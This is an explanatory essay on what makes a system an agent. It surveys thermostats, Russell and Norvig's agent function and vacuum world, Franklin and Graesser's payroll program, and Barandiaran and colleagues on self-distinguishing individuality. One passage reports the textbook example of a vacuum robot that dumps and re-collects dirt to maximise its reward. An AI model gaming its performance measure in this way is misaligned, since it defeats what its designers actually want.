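# What makes a system an agent: the requirements of individuality, perception, action and goals of its own

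## The question and the four requirements

In philosophy, biology and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts in an environment. Everyone agrees that human beings are agents. Researchers also apply the word to bacteria, robots, companies and computer programs, but they disagree about which of these are agents. Four requirements recur in this debate: an agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, and it must perceive, act and have goals. Writers' interpretations of these requirements range from ones so loose that a thermostat might qualify to ones so strict that no machine built so far does.

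### Diving and falling

Most people would say that a swimmer who dives off a cliff does something and that a stone that falls off the same cliff does not. Physics offers no obvious basis for this distinction, since gravity, air resistance and wind act on both by the same laws. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) compare a person who dives with a person who falls by accident. They say that, apart from a split second, the physical difference is probably too small for statistical measures of causation to detect, unless someone could collect a large sample of nearly identical plunges.

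In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, a doctoral thesis in artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in simulated and synthetic systems), Biehl (2018) describes a dilemma. An agent makes things happen, but if the laws of physics already determine everything that happens, the agent did not make any of it happen. So either the laws leave something open or there are no agents. Biehl grants that the laws determine everything, but still finds a question to ask. The same laws hold in a volume of space with a human in it and in one without, yet the two volumes differ. For instance, the one without humans or other agents is usually far less dangerous. One can ask what that difference consists in without supposing that anybody breaks a law of nature.

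The difference also shows up in energy. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, estimates that a whispered word carrying about 10⁻⁹ joules can set millions of people moving towards another country, whereas pushing them there by outside force would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules, at least eighteen orders of magnitude more. This gap alone does not distinguish agents, because a single skier's weight can also set off an avalanche. In both cases, a small trigger releases a large store of energy. Barandiaran wants to explain how the travellers generate their forces from within and in line with reasons, such as the warmer weather at their destination. He lists three traditional responses, which are to split reality into separate realms, to deny that agency properly exists, or, as he does, to hold that agency emerges from matter and deserves study at its own level.

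An older answer from the philosophy of action is that the diver meant to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* credits the modern version to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who explained action in terms of intention. If someone turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, alerting him is still her action, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". The standard theory that grew out of Davidson's work also requires that the right desires, beliefs and intentions cause the movement in the right way. This theory works for people but fits simpler creatures badly. Davidson thought that such attitudes require language. Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, argues that if agency presupposes cognition, then bacteria must be either mere automata or full-blown thinkers. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects more generally that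 starting from intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of more elementary kinds.

So the writers in this dispute mostly start with bacteria and simple machines. Barandiaran and colleagues want to begin from the simplest embodied behaviour and work upwards, and they like the word "agent" because it lets them study a behaving system without first settling what a representation or a mind is. This need not contradict the older theory, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, can be read as an account of intentional agency alone, with more basic kinds beneath it. Starting with simple systems leaves a good deal unexplained, since it is hard to see how anyone could account for a plan for next year without mental representations. But it also lets these writers address cases that the intention-based notion handles poorly. One school, the enactive approach,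 grounds mind and agency in the self-maintaining organisation of living things. Tomczyk (2025), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that only the enactive notion of agency can establish autonomous agency in groups and in combinations of humans and machines.

### A working definition and a thermostat

Biehl offers a working definition that puts the four requirements in one sentence. An agent is a distinguished entity that sits inside a strictly larger system and exhibits perception, action and goal-directedness. He reached it by editing a formula from Barandiaran and colleagues, who had looked over the definitions then in use and found a common core: a system does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in a particular environment. Biehl added perception because so many of the older definitions include it. He also replaced the environment with a "larger system", to stress that an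 agent can never, at any moment of its existence, be all that there is. The universe as a whole therefore fails to qualify. So does a soap bubble, which holds together as an entity without being an agent. (The rest of his thesis builds mathematical definitions of entity, action and perception, and leaves goals for later.)

An old-fashioned wall thermostat is a good test case. Its sensor is a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room cools. When it bends far enough, it closes an electrical contact, which switches on the boiler. As the room warms, the strip straightens, the contact opens and the boiler stops. A dial sets the temperature at which this happens, and somebody in the household has turned it to 20 degrees.

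It is unclear whether a thermostat is an individual, because where its boundary lies depends on one's purpose. An engineer could draw the boundary around the plastic box on the wall or around the whole heating system, since the box heats nothing without the boiler. Critics of loose definitions of agency emphasize this dependence on purpose.

Perception, in the undemanding sense, is an influence of the environment that affects what the system does next. Room temperature influences the thermostat in this way, but the colour of the wallpaper does not. If we describe the thermostat only by whether its contact is open or closed, it registers a room only as too cold or warm enough, so rooms at 12 and 17 degrees have the same effect on it.

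An action is a change that the system brings about rather than one that happens to it. A thermostat seems to act when it switches on the boiler, but not when it falls off the wall. Yet the cold room bent the thermostat's strip, so one could also say that the room switched on the boiler through the thermostat, and nothing in the mechanism rules out that description. The last requirement is a goal. The thermostat's goal is a room at 20 degrees, which raises the awkward question of who set it.

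### The perception-action loop

What the thermostat does to the room comes back to it. A closed contact leads to a warmer room, and a warmer room opens the contact. Researchers call such a cycle, in which a system's outputs alter its environment and so alter its own later inputs, a perception-action loop or sensorimotor loop. Biehl traces the idea back at least to Jakob von Uexküll in 1920 and suggests that Randall Beer's work of 1995, which treated cognition as a dynamical system, may have revived it. In 2004 Klyubin and colleagues wrote the loop down as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly. Let M stand for the state of the system, E for the state of the environment and t for the time step. In its barest form the loop then amounts to two dependencies:

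- M at time t+1 depends on M and E at time t;
- E at time t+1 depends on E and M at time t.

For the thermostat, M is the state of the contact, open or closed, and E is the room temperature. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same cycle in current engineering. A machine's action has a physical consequence, which leads to new observations, and these may change what the machine does next.

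The loop helps describe how an agent works, but it cannot distinguish agents from other systems. The earth and the moon satisfy both dependencies, since each one's position affects where the other goes. The two lines are also symmetrical, so swapping the letters makes the room the agent and the thermostat its environment. Anyone who thinks this is backwards needs a further condition to explain why. Barandiaran and colleagues propose one, called interactional asymmetry, which requires that the system itself, and not only its surroundings, modulate how the two are coupled. Biehl also worries that whoever writes down the loop has already decided which variables make up the agent, so the loop is of little help in finding where in the world the agents are.

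### Whose goals

Biehl calls his own definition "very weak" because it allows any agent to have any goal. He notes that stronger definitions require the goals to be intrinsic in some way. This can mean that the goals serve the agent's own interest, for example by keeping it in existence. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke are among those who argue for a requirement of this kind.

An extrinsic goal is one that a designer, user or observer assigns to a system. An intrinsic goal arises from the system's own organisation. A goal can be extrinsic even if it is physically inside the system. A thermostat's setting is inside the device, for example, but the householder chooses it, and the device holds the room at whatever temperature they choose. If someone rewired the thermostat to turn the heating on in a warm room and off in a cold one, the household would be too hot or too cold, but the thermostat would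 be unharmed and last just as long.

A bacterium that swims away from food for long enough starves. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal." A living thing persists only if it keeps doing what its survival requires, so there is something it ought to do whether or not anyone is observing it. Barandiaran and colleagues contrast this with the planets, which cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. A thermostat can fail, but the standard it fails to meet is the householder's.

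An obvious difficulty is that people take many of their goals from parents, employers and custom, and nobody concludes that people are not agents. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that even when a norm comes partly from outside, the individual takes it over, acts on it and succeeds or fails, and the outcome has some effect on the individual. That seems right about people. But it makes the origin of a goal matter less than how failure affects the system, and that test is also hard to apply. If a programmer deletes every chess program that loses, losing affects the program, but it is far from clear that this makes winning the program's own goal.

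### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for agency if nothing can be an agent without it, and a set of conditions is sufficient if anything that meets them all is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues propose three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Normativity means that a system's activity can succeed or fail by a standard the system itself sets. They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient for minimal agency. For example, a kitten whose mother moves it closer to warm it up meets two of the conditions, because it is an individual and the warmth meets a need of its own. But the kitten is not the agent in this exchange, because the mother is doing the work.

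Their argument that the three conditions are sufficient for agency is weaker. They say they find it very difficult to conceive of a system that meets all three and is not an agent, but that difficulty doesn't show that no such system is possible.

A single counterexample can refute a claim of either kind. As Biehl remarks, if there is a green agent, then a definition on which every agent is blue must be wrong. But both sides have to accept that the green thing is an agent. Many authors count bacteria as agents, while others refuse because bacteria seem to lack representations, and companies and nation states are more controversial than robots. After collecting a number of definitions in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind, and they admitted that theirs had too. Someone who starts with bacteria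 will tend to see survival as central to agency, while someone who starts with software probably won't.

### What a definition is for

Much of the disagreement over examples comes from a disagreement about what a definition of "agent" is for. It can be a tool for people who design or analyse systems, or an account of what agents are, which is true or false regardless of what anyone finds convenient. Writers do not always say which kind of definition they are giving.

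*Physical AI* defines a physical agent as a goal-directed, relatively autonomous unit that perceives physical conditions, acts through its body and uses feedback to adjust what it does next. The definition is a tool for separating such machines from digital agents, which act on information and reach the physical world only through some other system. It leaves open where the goal came from, which may not matter to an engineer who wants a robot to stack shelves. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, on which an agent is anything one can view as perceiving and acting, serves a similar purpose. Because these definitions are tools, the strongest objection to calling a thermostat an agent is that the label is unhelpful, rather than that a thermostat is not really an agent.

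The protest is directly relevant to the second purpose. In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only something that people ascribe to them, and anyone who wants an account of what agents are has to take a position on that. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that it is essential, and they want to ground a system's individuality and norms in the system itself rather than in an observer's judgment. They also think a deeper definition would improve scientific models and help people build artificial agents, so they are claiming that theirs is the better tool for engineers too.

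A definition of this second sort might be checked against more than intuition. Barandiaran and colleagues treat theirs as a proposal that they may have to revise in light of experiments and models. Biehl describes a test that assumes researchers could model beakers of suitable chemicals exactly. A formal definition would pass if it reliably predicted which starting conditions and outside influences lead to an agent in the beaker, such as a bacterium, and if almost everyone agreed that the result was an agent. His own definition had not passed any such test, and he did not expect it to in the near future.

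## Russell and Norvig's practical definition: whatever can be viewed as perceiving and acting

The best-known definition of "agent" in artificial intelligence comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed "as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that ...". According to *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, 200 colleges and universities used the book in 1995. The fourth edition, *Artificial Intelligence A Modern Approach* (2020), uses "actuators" instead of "effectors" but otherwise keeps the same wording.

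Russell and Norvig's examples have changed more than their definition. The human agent still senses with eyes and ears and acts with hands, legs and voice, and the robot still has cameras and motors. But in 1995 they described a software agent's percepts and actions only as strings of bits. By 2020 their software agents received files, network packets and whatever people typed, touched or said, and acted by writing files, sending packets and producing displays or sounds.

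Of the four requirements, the definition covers perception and action. It leaves individuality to whoever applies it, and it doesn't mention goals.

### From percepts to actions

A percept is whatever an agent's sensors are picking up at a given moment, and a percept sequence is everything the agent has ever perceived. What an agent does next may depend on its built-in knowledge and on the whole of that sequence, but not on anything it hasn't perceived. So a complete list of what it would do after every possible percept sequence would, in Russell and Norvig's view, cover more or less everything there is to say about it. They call this the agent function. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the book, writes it as

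f : P* → A

where P is the set of possible percepts, P* is the set of all finite sequences of them, and A is the set of actions.

In principle, an experimenter could find this function by trying every sequence on the agent and recording the response in a table, but the table would be far too long. Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for an agent that only plays chess would have about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, a number with 155 digits. Engineers therefore write an agent program, which computes each action instead of looking it up. The program runs on an architecture, the textbook's term for a computing device with its sensors and actuators, and the architecture and program together make up the agent.

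Many programs can implement the same agent function. One of the 1995 examples is the square-root key on a calculator. A designer could store a huge table of roots, or write a few lines of code that start from a guess and improve it until its square is close enough to the number entered. Either way, the same keystrokes produce the same display. The agent function describes only behaviour seen from outside, so a living thing and a machine that responded identically to everything would have the same one.

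### The vacuum world

The textbook's running example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B, each of which is clean or dirty. The robot perceives which square it is in and whether there is dirt there. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One simple rule for it is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. Some rows of the resulting agent function are:

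| What the robot has perceived so far | What it does next |
|---|---|
| A dirty | Suck |
| B dirty | Suck |
| A clean | Move right |
| B clean | Move left |
| A clean, then A clean again | Move right |
| A clean, then A dirty | Suck |
| A dirty, then A clean, then B dirty | Suck |

The first six rows appear in *Intelligent Agents*, the same chapter in an earlier edition, and the last follows from the rule. The sequence in the fifth row never occurs if moving always works, because a robot that finds A clean moves right and gets its next percept from B. The function still has an entry for it because it covers every possible sequence, not just the ones this robot will encounter.

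Nothing so far makes one way of filling in the right-hand column better than another. For that, someone has to supply a performance measure, a rule that scores the sequence of states the environment goes through. Suppose that the robot starts in A, both squares are dirty, and squares stay clean once the robot has cleaned them. One measure awards a point for each clean square at the end of each time step. Another does the same but subtracts a point for every move. The first six steps then score as follows:

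| Step | Percept | Action | Clean squares | Clean squares minus moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dirty | Suck | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A clean | Right | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | B dirty | Suck | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | B clean | Left | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | A clean | Right | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | B clean | Left | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | | 10 | 6 |

A robot that stops once it has seen that both squares are clean also gets 10 on the first measure, but it moves only once, so it gets 9 on the second. Over the 1,000 steps that the textbook allows, both robots score 1,998 on the first measure. On the second, the robot that keeps moving scores 1,000 and the one that stops scores 1,997. The robot that stops needs some memory, because when it perceives that B is clean, its next action depends on whether it has already checked A.

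Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that selects, for each percept sequence, the action that it can expect to maximise the performance measure, given that sequence and its built-in knowledge. The restless robot is an agent under both measures, but it is rational only under the first, because there no other agent can expect to do better.

Choosing a performance measure is difficult. If the designer rewards the amount of dirt that the robot collects in an eight-hour shift, a robot that can empty its bag does best by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Russell and Norvig advise designers to score what they want in the environment instead of how they think the agent should behave. Their formalism also allows a measure they jokingly imagined in the first edition, which gives top marks to a vacuum cleaner that works quietly and still finds time to go windsurfing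 at the weekend.

### Drawing the boundary

To apply the definition, someone must first separate the agent from its environment. Russell and Norvig say the environment could be the entire universe, but in practice it is the part "whose state we care about when designing this agent", where "we" means the designers.

Their automated taxi, like the thermostat, shows that the boundary between agent and environment depends on the purpose of whoever draws it. The taxi's sensors include cameras for the road, but also a speedometer, an accelerometer and the usual sensors for engine, fuel and electrics. The agent controls the engine through the accelerator. Because the agent both perceives and acts on the engine, the engine is part of its environment, even though it is inside the taxi. A pedestrian would draw the boundary around the whole car.

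The same freedom affects how many agents there are. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that maintains a Unix file system. One part of it moves through the directories, one compresses files, one makes backups, and one puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. Each part senses, acts and has a simple agenda, so *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* counts Sumpy both as one agent and as a system of several.

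### "Can be viewed as"

In the first edition, Russell and Norvig apply their definition to a clock. They say one can think of a clock as an inanimate object or as a simple agent that does the right thing by moving its hands. It is a degenerate agent because nothing that happens outside affects what it does, so its percept sequence is empty. If the owner flies from California to Australia, the clock will show the wrong time, but they say it is still acting rationally because it cannot perceive the change.

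Strictly, something that perceives nothing shouldn't meet their definition. They count the clock as an agent anyway, which suggests that they never meant the definition as a test. They describe the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" that sorts the world into agents and everything else. In later editions, they illustrate this with a calculator. One could view it as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone types "2 + 2 =", but they think this would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

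Russell and Norvig discuss when to treat something as an agent, using the example of a taxi that meets another vehicle. The taxi could treat that vehicle as an agent or as an object that obeys the laws of physics, like waves at the beach or leaves in the wind. They admit that they have explained which things one may view as agents but not which things one must. They suggest asking whether the other vehicle's behaviour is *best* described as maximising a performance measure that depends on what the taxi does. This is a much stricter standard than "can be viewed as". One can describe a leaf as trying to reach the gutter, but this doesn't help to predict anything that the wind does not already explain. Other researchers have developed formal tests of when a system is best viewed as an agent.

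David Poole and Alan Mackworth treat purpose similarly in their own textbook. In its section *Agents Situated in Environments*, they write that whether an agent has goals or preferences is "a modeling assumption". For example, it may be appropriate to model a drug-sniffing dog as purposive, but a dog that is just part of the surroundings as non-purposive. They group all non-purposive agents under the name "nature". The same dog could therefore have a purpose in one model and be part of nature in another.

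### Goals from outside

Russell and Norvig bring in goals only when they ask what makes a good agent. In 1995 they wanted an objective performance measure "imposed by some authority", meaning outside observers. They decided against asking agents how satisfied they were with their own work, because some could not answer and others would fool themselves, as people do when they decide they never wanted what they failed to get. In the fourth edition they say more bluntly that humans have desires and preferences of their own and machines do not, so the performance measure is at first in the mind of the designer or the users.

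A version of the performance measure can be stored in the machine. A goal-based taxi stores its destination, and a utility-based agent has a utility function, which scores how desirable a state is. The textbook describes this function as an internalisation of the performance measure. Such a goal is still extrinsic, like a thermostat's setting. The simple vacuum robot has no goal in its program, but it is perfectly rational under the right measure. So it makes no difference, when judging an agent, whether the goal is stored in the machine or exists only in the designer's head.

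In Russell and Norvig's account, a learning agent has a component called the critic, which compares results with a fixed performance standard. A chess program may perceive that it has checkmated its opponent, but it needs the standard to register this as a success. Russell and Norvig recommend thinking of the standard as outside the agent, because the agent must not be free to adjust it to suit its own behaviour. They add that one can understand pain and hunger in animals as hard-wired standards of this kind. That seems to put an animal's hunger outside the agent, even though it is inside the animal. Writers who ground goals in metabolism would place hunger inside the agent, because they think the need for food is what makes the goal the animal's own. Part of the disagreement about goals is therefore about where the agent's boundary lies.

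In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig also worry that designers may specify the wrong performance measure, and they propose agents that start out uncertain about the measure and learn more about it from people. Suppose a taxi blows its horn continuously to make sure pedestrians know it is coming. If the pedestrians cover their ears, swear and perhaps cut the wires to the horn, the taxi can treat this as evidence about what people prefer. Such a taxi is much more flexible, but the preferences it learns about are still the pedestrians'.

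### What the textbook means by autonomy

Russell and Norvig require autonomy of a system only if it is to be a rational agent. In the fourth edition, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. In 1995 they illustrated this with a clockmaker who knows in advance that a customer will travel to Australia and builds in a mechanism to adjust the hands on the right day. The clock would behave successfully, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the clockmaker.

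Two of their other examples are insects. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest, and if someone takes the ball away, the beetle still makes the movements of plugging the nest. A female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow and goes in to check that all is well before pulling it inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even when this happens dozens of times. She is following a plan that evolved, and she cannot learn that the plan is failing.

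Autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense concerns where a system's knowledge comes from, so a vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt tends to appear is more autonomous than a wasp. The enactive approach uses the word for a different property and would reverse the ranking, because the wasp keeps itself alive and the vacuum cleaner does nothing comparable. Russell and Norvig call their sense stronger than the ordinary engineering one, in which an autonomous vehicle is one that no human is directly controlling. Yet a system that learned everything it knows would be autonomous in their sense even if a designer set all of its goals and decided what counts as success.

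### Franklin and Graesser's payroll program

An obvious complaint about the definition is that almost everything satisfies it. Franklin and Graesser wanted to know how a software agent differs from an ordinary program, and the textbook's definition didn't help them. If the environment is whatever provides input and receives output, and taking input counts as sensing and producing output as acting, then every program is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues object more generally that definitions of this kind use words like "sensing" and "action" without explaining them. To decide whether a system is an agent, one must first decide whether it acts, which is much the same question.

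*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* reviews ten definitions, along with an internet FAQ that gives no authoritative one, and repeatedly checks which of them exclude a payroll program. Franklin and Graesser found that the definitions drew on two ordinary senses of the word: someone who acts, and someone who acts in another's place with permission. Since anyone who acts for another also acts, they set out to define the first sense. Their autonomous agent is a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda" and in a way that affects what it senses later. They add that nobody else should have to supply its input or interpret its output.

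They say the payroll program is not an agent for two reasons. Its output would not normally affect what it senses later, and it does not act over time, since it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until it is called again. A spell checker started from a menu is usually not an agent for the same reasons, but one that monitors typing and corrects mistakes as they occur might be.

The word "normally" is needed because a payroll program's output can affect its later input. If a payslip is wrong, the employee may complain, and a clerk may enter a correction that the program reads the following month. The output has then affected the input, provided that the environment includes the office as well as the computer. Franklin and Graesser had objected that the textbook definition depends heavily on what one takes the environment to be, and they openly accept that theirs does too. They say that a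 system is an agent only with respect to some environment, and that a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark. The condition about time does not clearly exclude every payroll program either. In discussing another definition, they ask what to say of one that calls itself on a certain day of the month.

The thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition, since it runs continuously and affects what it senses later. They put it at the low end of agency, with one or two senses and a single action, and remark that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes. Its agenda is the householder's, but they allow an agenda that another agent has designed in, so the word "own" excludes very little. Froese and Ziemke object to this because they require goals that arise from the system itself. The definition still needs an agenda, because without one the earth and the moon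 would also qualify, as long as the pull of gravity counts as sensing.

Franklin and Graesser concede that their class of agents is too large to be useful as it stands. They suggest adding properties to mark out smaller classes, such as mobile agents or agents that learn, much as mathematicians define a broad kind of space and then study spaces with some further property. Starting with a broad definition and drawing the useful distinctions afterwards brings them fairly close to Russell and Norvig, whom they quote with approval as saying that the notion of an agent is a tool.

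### Other definitions of the 1990s

Some of their contemporaries did include goals in the definition. Pattie Maes, a pioneer of agent research at the MIT Media Lab, defined agents in 1995 as computational systems that inhabit a complex, dynamic environment, sense and act in it autonomously, and so realise goals or tasks "for which they are designed". These goals are the designer's. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* leaves it unclear whether her conditions exclude a payroll program. Randall Beer's definition of the same year, as Barandiaran and colleagues quote it, covers any embodied system that pursues "internal or external goals by its own actions" in continuous, long-term interaction with its surroundings. This appears to exclude the payroll program, which has no body, and to include the thermostat, because the goal can be external.

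Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, also in 1995, were mainly concerned with software. They required an agent to communicate, as well as to be autonomous, sense and act. That makes sense for programs that have to deal with one another, but it is hard to see why a robot working alone on the sea floor should not count as an agent. Franklin and Graesser ask whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language would count. José Brustoloni's earlier definition required purposeful action in the real world, which would exclude all software. Tim Smithers required only that a system initiate and maintain an ongoing interaction with its environment as an essential part of its normal functioning, and did not mention goals.

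Each added condition tends to exclude something that another researcher called an agent. None of these five definitions requires a goal to originate in the system. An IBM white paper of the period instead described intelligent agents as software that works on behalf of a user or another program. In 2000 the biologist Stuart Kauffman defined an agent as something that can act "on its own behalf", whereas the engineering definitions had mostly not specified whose behalf an agent acts on.

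### Judging the definition by its use

Russell and Norvig could accept most of these criticisms and keep their definition. If the definition is a tool, we should judge it by whether it helps people analyse and build things, and the fact that it can also be applied to absurd cases doesn't count against it.

There is some evidence that the definition is useful. Russell and Norvig write that artificial intelligence concentrated for most of its history on isolated components, such as theorem-provers and vision systems, but that most researchers now accept the need to study whole agents. The definition suits that view because it treats whatever happens inside the system as a link between its inputs and outputs. It also leads designers to specify the performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors before they write any code. And it applies to software and robots alike. Russell and Norvig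 compare a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt, where the lighting never changes and the only choices are to accept or reject, with a program that flies a simulated 747. The simulated task is much harder, and a definition limited to the real world would exclude it.

The breadth of the definition does little harm here, because people designing a taxi don't need it to rule out stones. Russell and Norvig say that artificial intelligence deals with artefacts that have significant computing power and face nontrivial decisions. In practice, these restrictions exclude what critics wanted the definition itself to exclude.

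Later writers have kept the definition. *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, 2024) reviews definitions by Maes, Franklin and Graesser, and others, and adopts Russell and Norvig's, including the term "effectors". Its classification then includes desktop computers, as agents that don't move by themselves, and "inactive agents", which do the same thing whatever happens around them. There seems to be little benefit in calling such things agents, and Russell and Norvig's own remark about the calculator would apply to them. I2AI's *Environments & Agents*, material for a university course apparently held in the summer of 2026, still teaches the agent function and the agent program. It says a calculator is technically an agent but that seeing it as one gives "no design leverage". Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence* requires even less, introducing an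 agent simply as something that acts in an environment.

The appeal to usefulness works best for people who already know which system they are dealing with. A biologist who sees a droplet crawling across a dish may want to know whether it is moving itself or being moved by the liquid around it. The biologist can view the droplet as an agent, but that doesn't help answer the question. The stricter standard from the taxi example, which requires the description to be the best one available, would at least give the biologist something to investigate. It still wouldn't settle whether the droplet has anything to gain or lose by reaching the other side.

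The word "agent" also has implications outside engineering that the textbook did not intend, because people hold agents responsible and credit them with interests. Calling a program an agent in Russell and Norvig's sense means that one can describe it as having inputs and outputs, which is also true of a calculator. It does not imply that the program has purposes of its own, and Russell and Norvig themselves say that machines have none.

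## Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde on why individuality comes before action

Russell and Norvig let the designer decide where an agent ends and its environment begins. Barandiaran and colleagues think this skips the hardest part. They object that earlier writers took the agent's identity for granted, or thought it trivial, and went straight to how the agent relates to its world, such as whether it represents the world or adapts to it. In their view, there must be an individual before there can be any such relation. Their first condition for agency is therefore individuality, by which they mean that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings by its own activity.

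### The argument from the observer

In a uniform gas, no part differs from any other, so nothing separates a system from its environment. Once there are distinct and fairly stable components, an observer can draw the boundary in too many ways, putting any of the components inside the system and leaving the rest outside. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of a "workplace" consisting of a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp. Nothing holds the five objects together, and as a group they do nothing to set themselves apart from the rest of the room. They form a system only because someone finds it useful to treat them as one, for example when furnishing an office.

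Gravity keeps the planets in their orbits, and the parts of a clock interlock. Barandiaran and colleagues say that being held together by physical forces doesn't settle what belongs to the clock "as a clock". The winding key may be in a drawer, and whether it counts as part of the clock depends on somebody's interest in telling the time. They think people usually call robots agents on similar grounds, because a robot's body holds together and moves as a unit, and the robot does something its designer considers useful.

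Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde take their distinction between the identity of artefacts and that of organisms from an essay Hans Jonas published in 1968. People give an artefact its identity. A clock remains the same clock because people remember it and keep treating it as one, so its identity depends on theirs. Jonas wrote that an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must be able to define its own identity, and that in doing so it also defines an environment. If an observer had to draw every agent's boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer to draw its boundary, and so on without end. They add that an agent need not define its identity unaided, since agents develop and evolve in dependence on other agents.

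### What the regress supports

The regress supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Stopping it requires at least one agent whose identity doesn't come from an observer, but not every agent has to be like that. A self-distinguishing engineer can draw a boundary around a robot without anyone having to draw one around her, which is how Jonas describes artefacts. So someone who thinks that robots are agents whose boundaries are drawn by others could accept the whole argument.

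Being an individual also differs from being identified as one. Identifying a bacterium takes an observer, as identifying a clock does, but bacteria were individuals long before anyone had a microscope. The regress arises only when something is a system because somebody treats it as one, as with the workplace.

A pebble fits neither description, because it stays in one piece when kicked, whether or not anyone thinks of it as a unit, yet it does nothing to keep itself a pebble. Barandiaran seems to allow for such things in his 2025 restatement. He begins with cohesion, the property by which a system remains a unit despite internal and external disturbances, and he attributes it to rocks and planetary systems. The regress does not exclude them, because their unity does not depend on an observer. He denies that they are agents for other reasons, including that they cannot perform work.

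Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, argue for self-distinction without using a regress. An investigator can zoom in on part of a bacterium or out to the whole Petri dish, and either view may suit some project. But only the bacterium produces the boundary that separates it from everything else, and they claim it does so regardless of anyone's project. This argument is better because it identifies something that the bacterium does but the dish doesn't. It still requires a way to tell which processes belong to the bacterium.

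### Why actions and norms need an individual

Barandiaran and colleagues call individuality a precondition for interactional asymmetry and normativity, because neither makes much sense without a system to attribute it to. A gas presses on the walls of its container, but they deny that it has an identity of its own, since the container limits it in space. Without that identity, the gas can't be credited with an action or blamed for a failure.

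Part of this argument requires only a fairly weak kind of individual. To say that the boiler is making the noise and the radiator isn't, we only have to tell the two apart, and neither has to produce itself. A stronger, self-distinguishing individual is needed if success is judged by whether the system keeps going, which is where Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde think norms begin. There must then be something that keeps going through its own activity and could fail to. Their case for self-distinguishing individuals therefore seems to depend more on their view of norms than on the regress, and anyone content with extrinsic goals has much less reason to accept it.

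### A network of processes that need one another

The first clause of the 2009 definition is meant to identify an individual without relying on an observer's purposes. It does this by picking out a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. Any of these processes would tend to run down if isolated from the rest. Barandiaran and colleagues use "process" broadly, to cover chemical reactions, tissues, patterns of brain activity and even social habits. One process may depend on another for materials, energy or stability.

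Suppose that sunlight enables process A, A enables B, B enables C, and C enables A. C also gives off heat.

| Process | Depends on | Enables | Part of the individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | None of the others | A | No, it would continue without them |
| A | Sunlight and C | B | Yes |
| B | A | C | Yes |
| C | B | A and heat | Yes |
| Heat | C | None of the others | No, none of them needs it |

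If C stops, A runs down, then B does, and nothing is left to restart C, but the sun keeps shining. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude environmental processes from the network because these processes don't depend on it, even though it depends on them and may affect them.

They define the environment less clearly, as the outside processes that can affect the system and are affected by it. Taken strictly, this excludes the sunlight, which the system doesn't affect, and the heat, which doesn't affect the system. Presumably they mean that an effect in either direction is enough.

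The thermostat is part of a loop, but it fails the first clause because the parts of that loop do not sustain one another as A, B and C do. When the boiler warms the room, it opens the contact that it depends on, and the metal strip would last just as well outside the thermostat.

If A needs warmth and gets it from C's heat, the heat belongs to the individual, even if it is outside anything we would call its skin. Similarly, a spider builds and repairs its web, and the web catches the flies that feed the spider. By the first clause, catching flies in the web appears to be as much a part of the individual as the spider's digestion. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether features of the environment that repeatedly depend on the agent should count as part of it, but leave that question open, along with the status of tools.

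Taken literally, the clause also admits too much. Suppose there is a second loop, in which D enables E, E enables F and F enables D, and that B also enables D. Each of the six processes then depends on another and enables another, so together they meet the condition. Yet A, B and C would carry on without the second loop, much as grass would carry on without the rabbit that eats it. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde exclude environmental processes, which suggests that they don't want to count all six as one individual.

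A stricter condition would require each process in the network to depend, directly or through others, on every other process in it. Mathematicians call the largest set of this kind a strongly connected component. Under this condition, A, B and C form one individual and D, E and F another.

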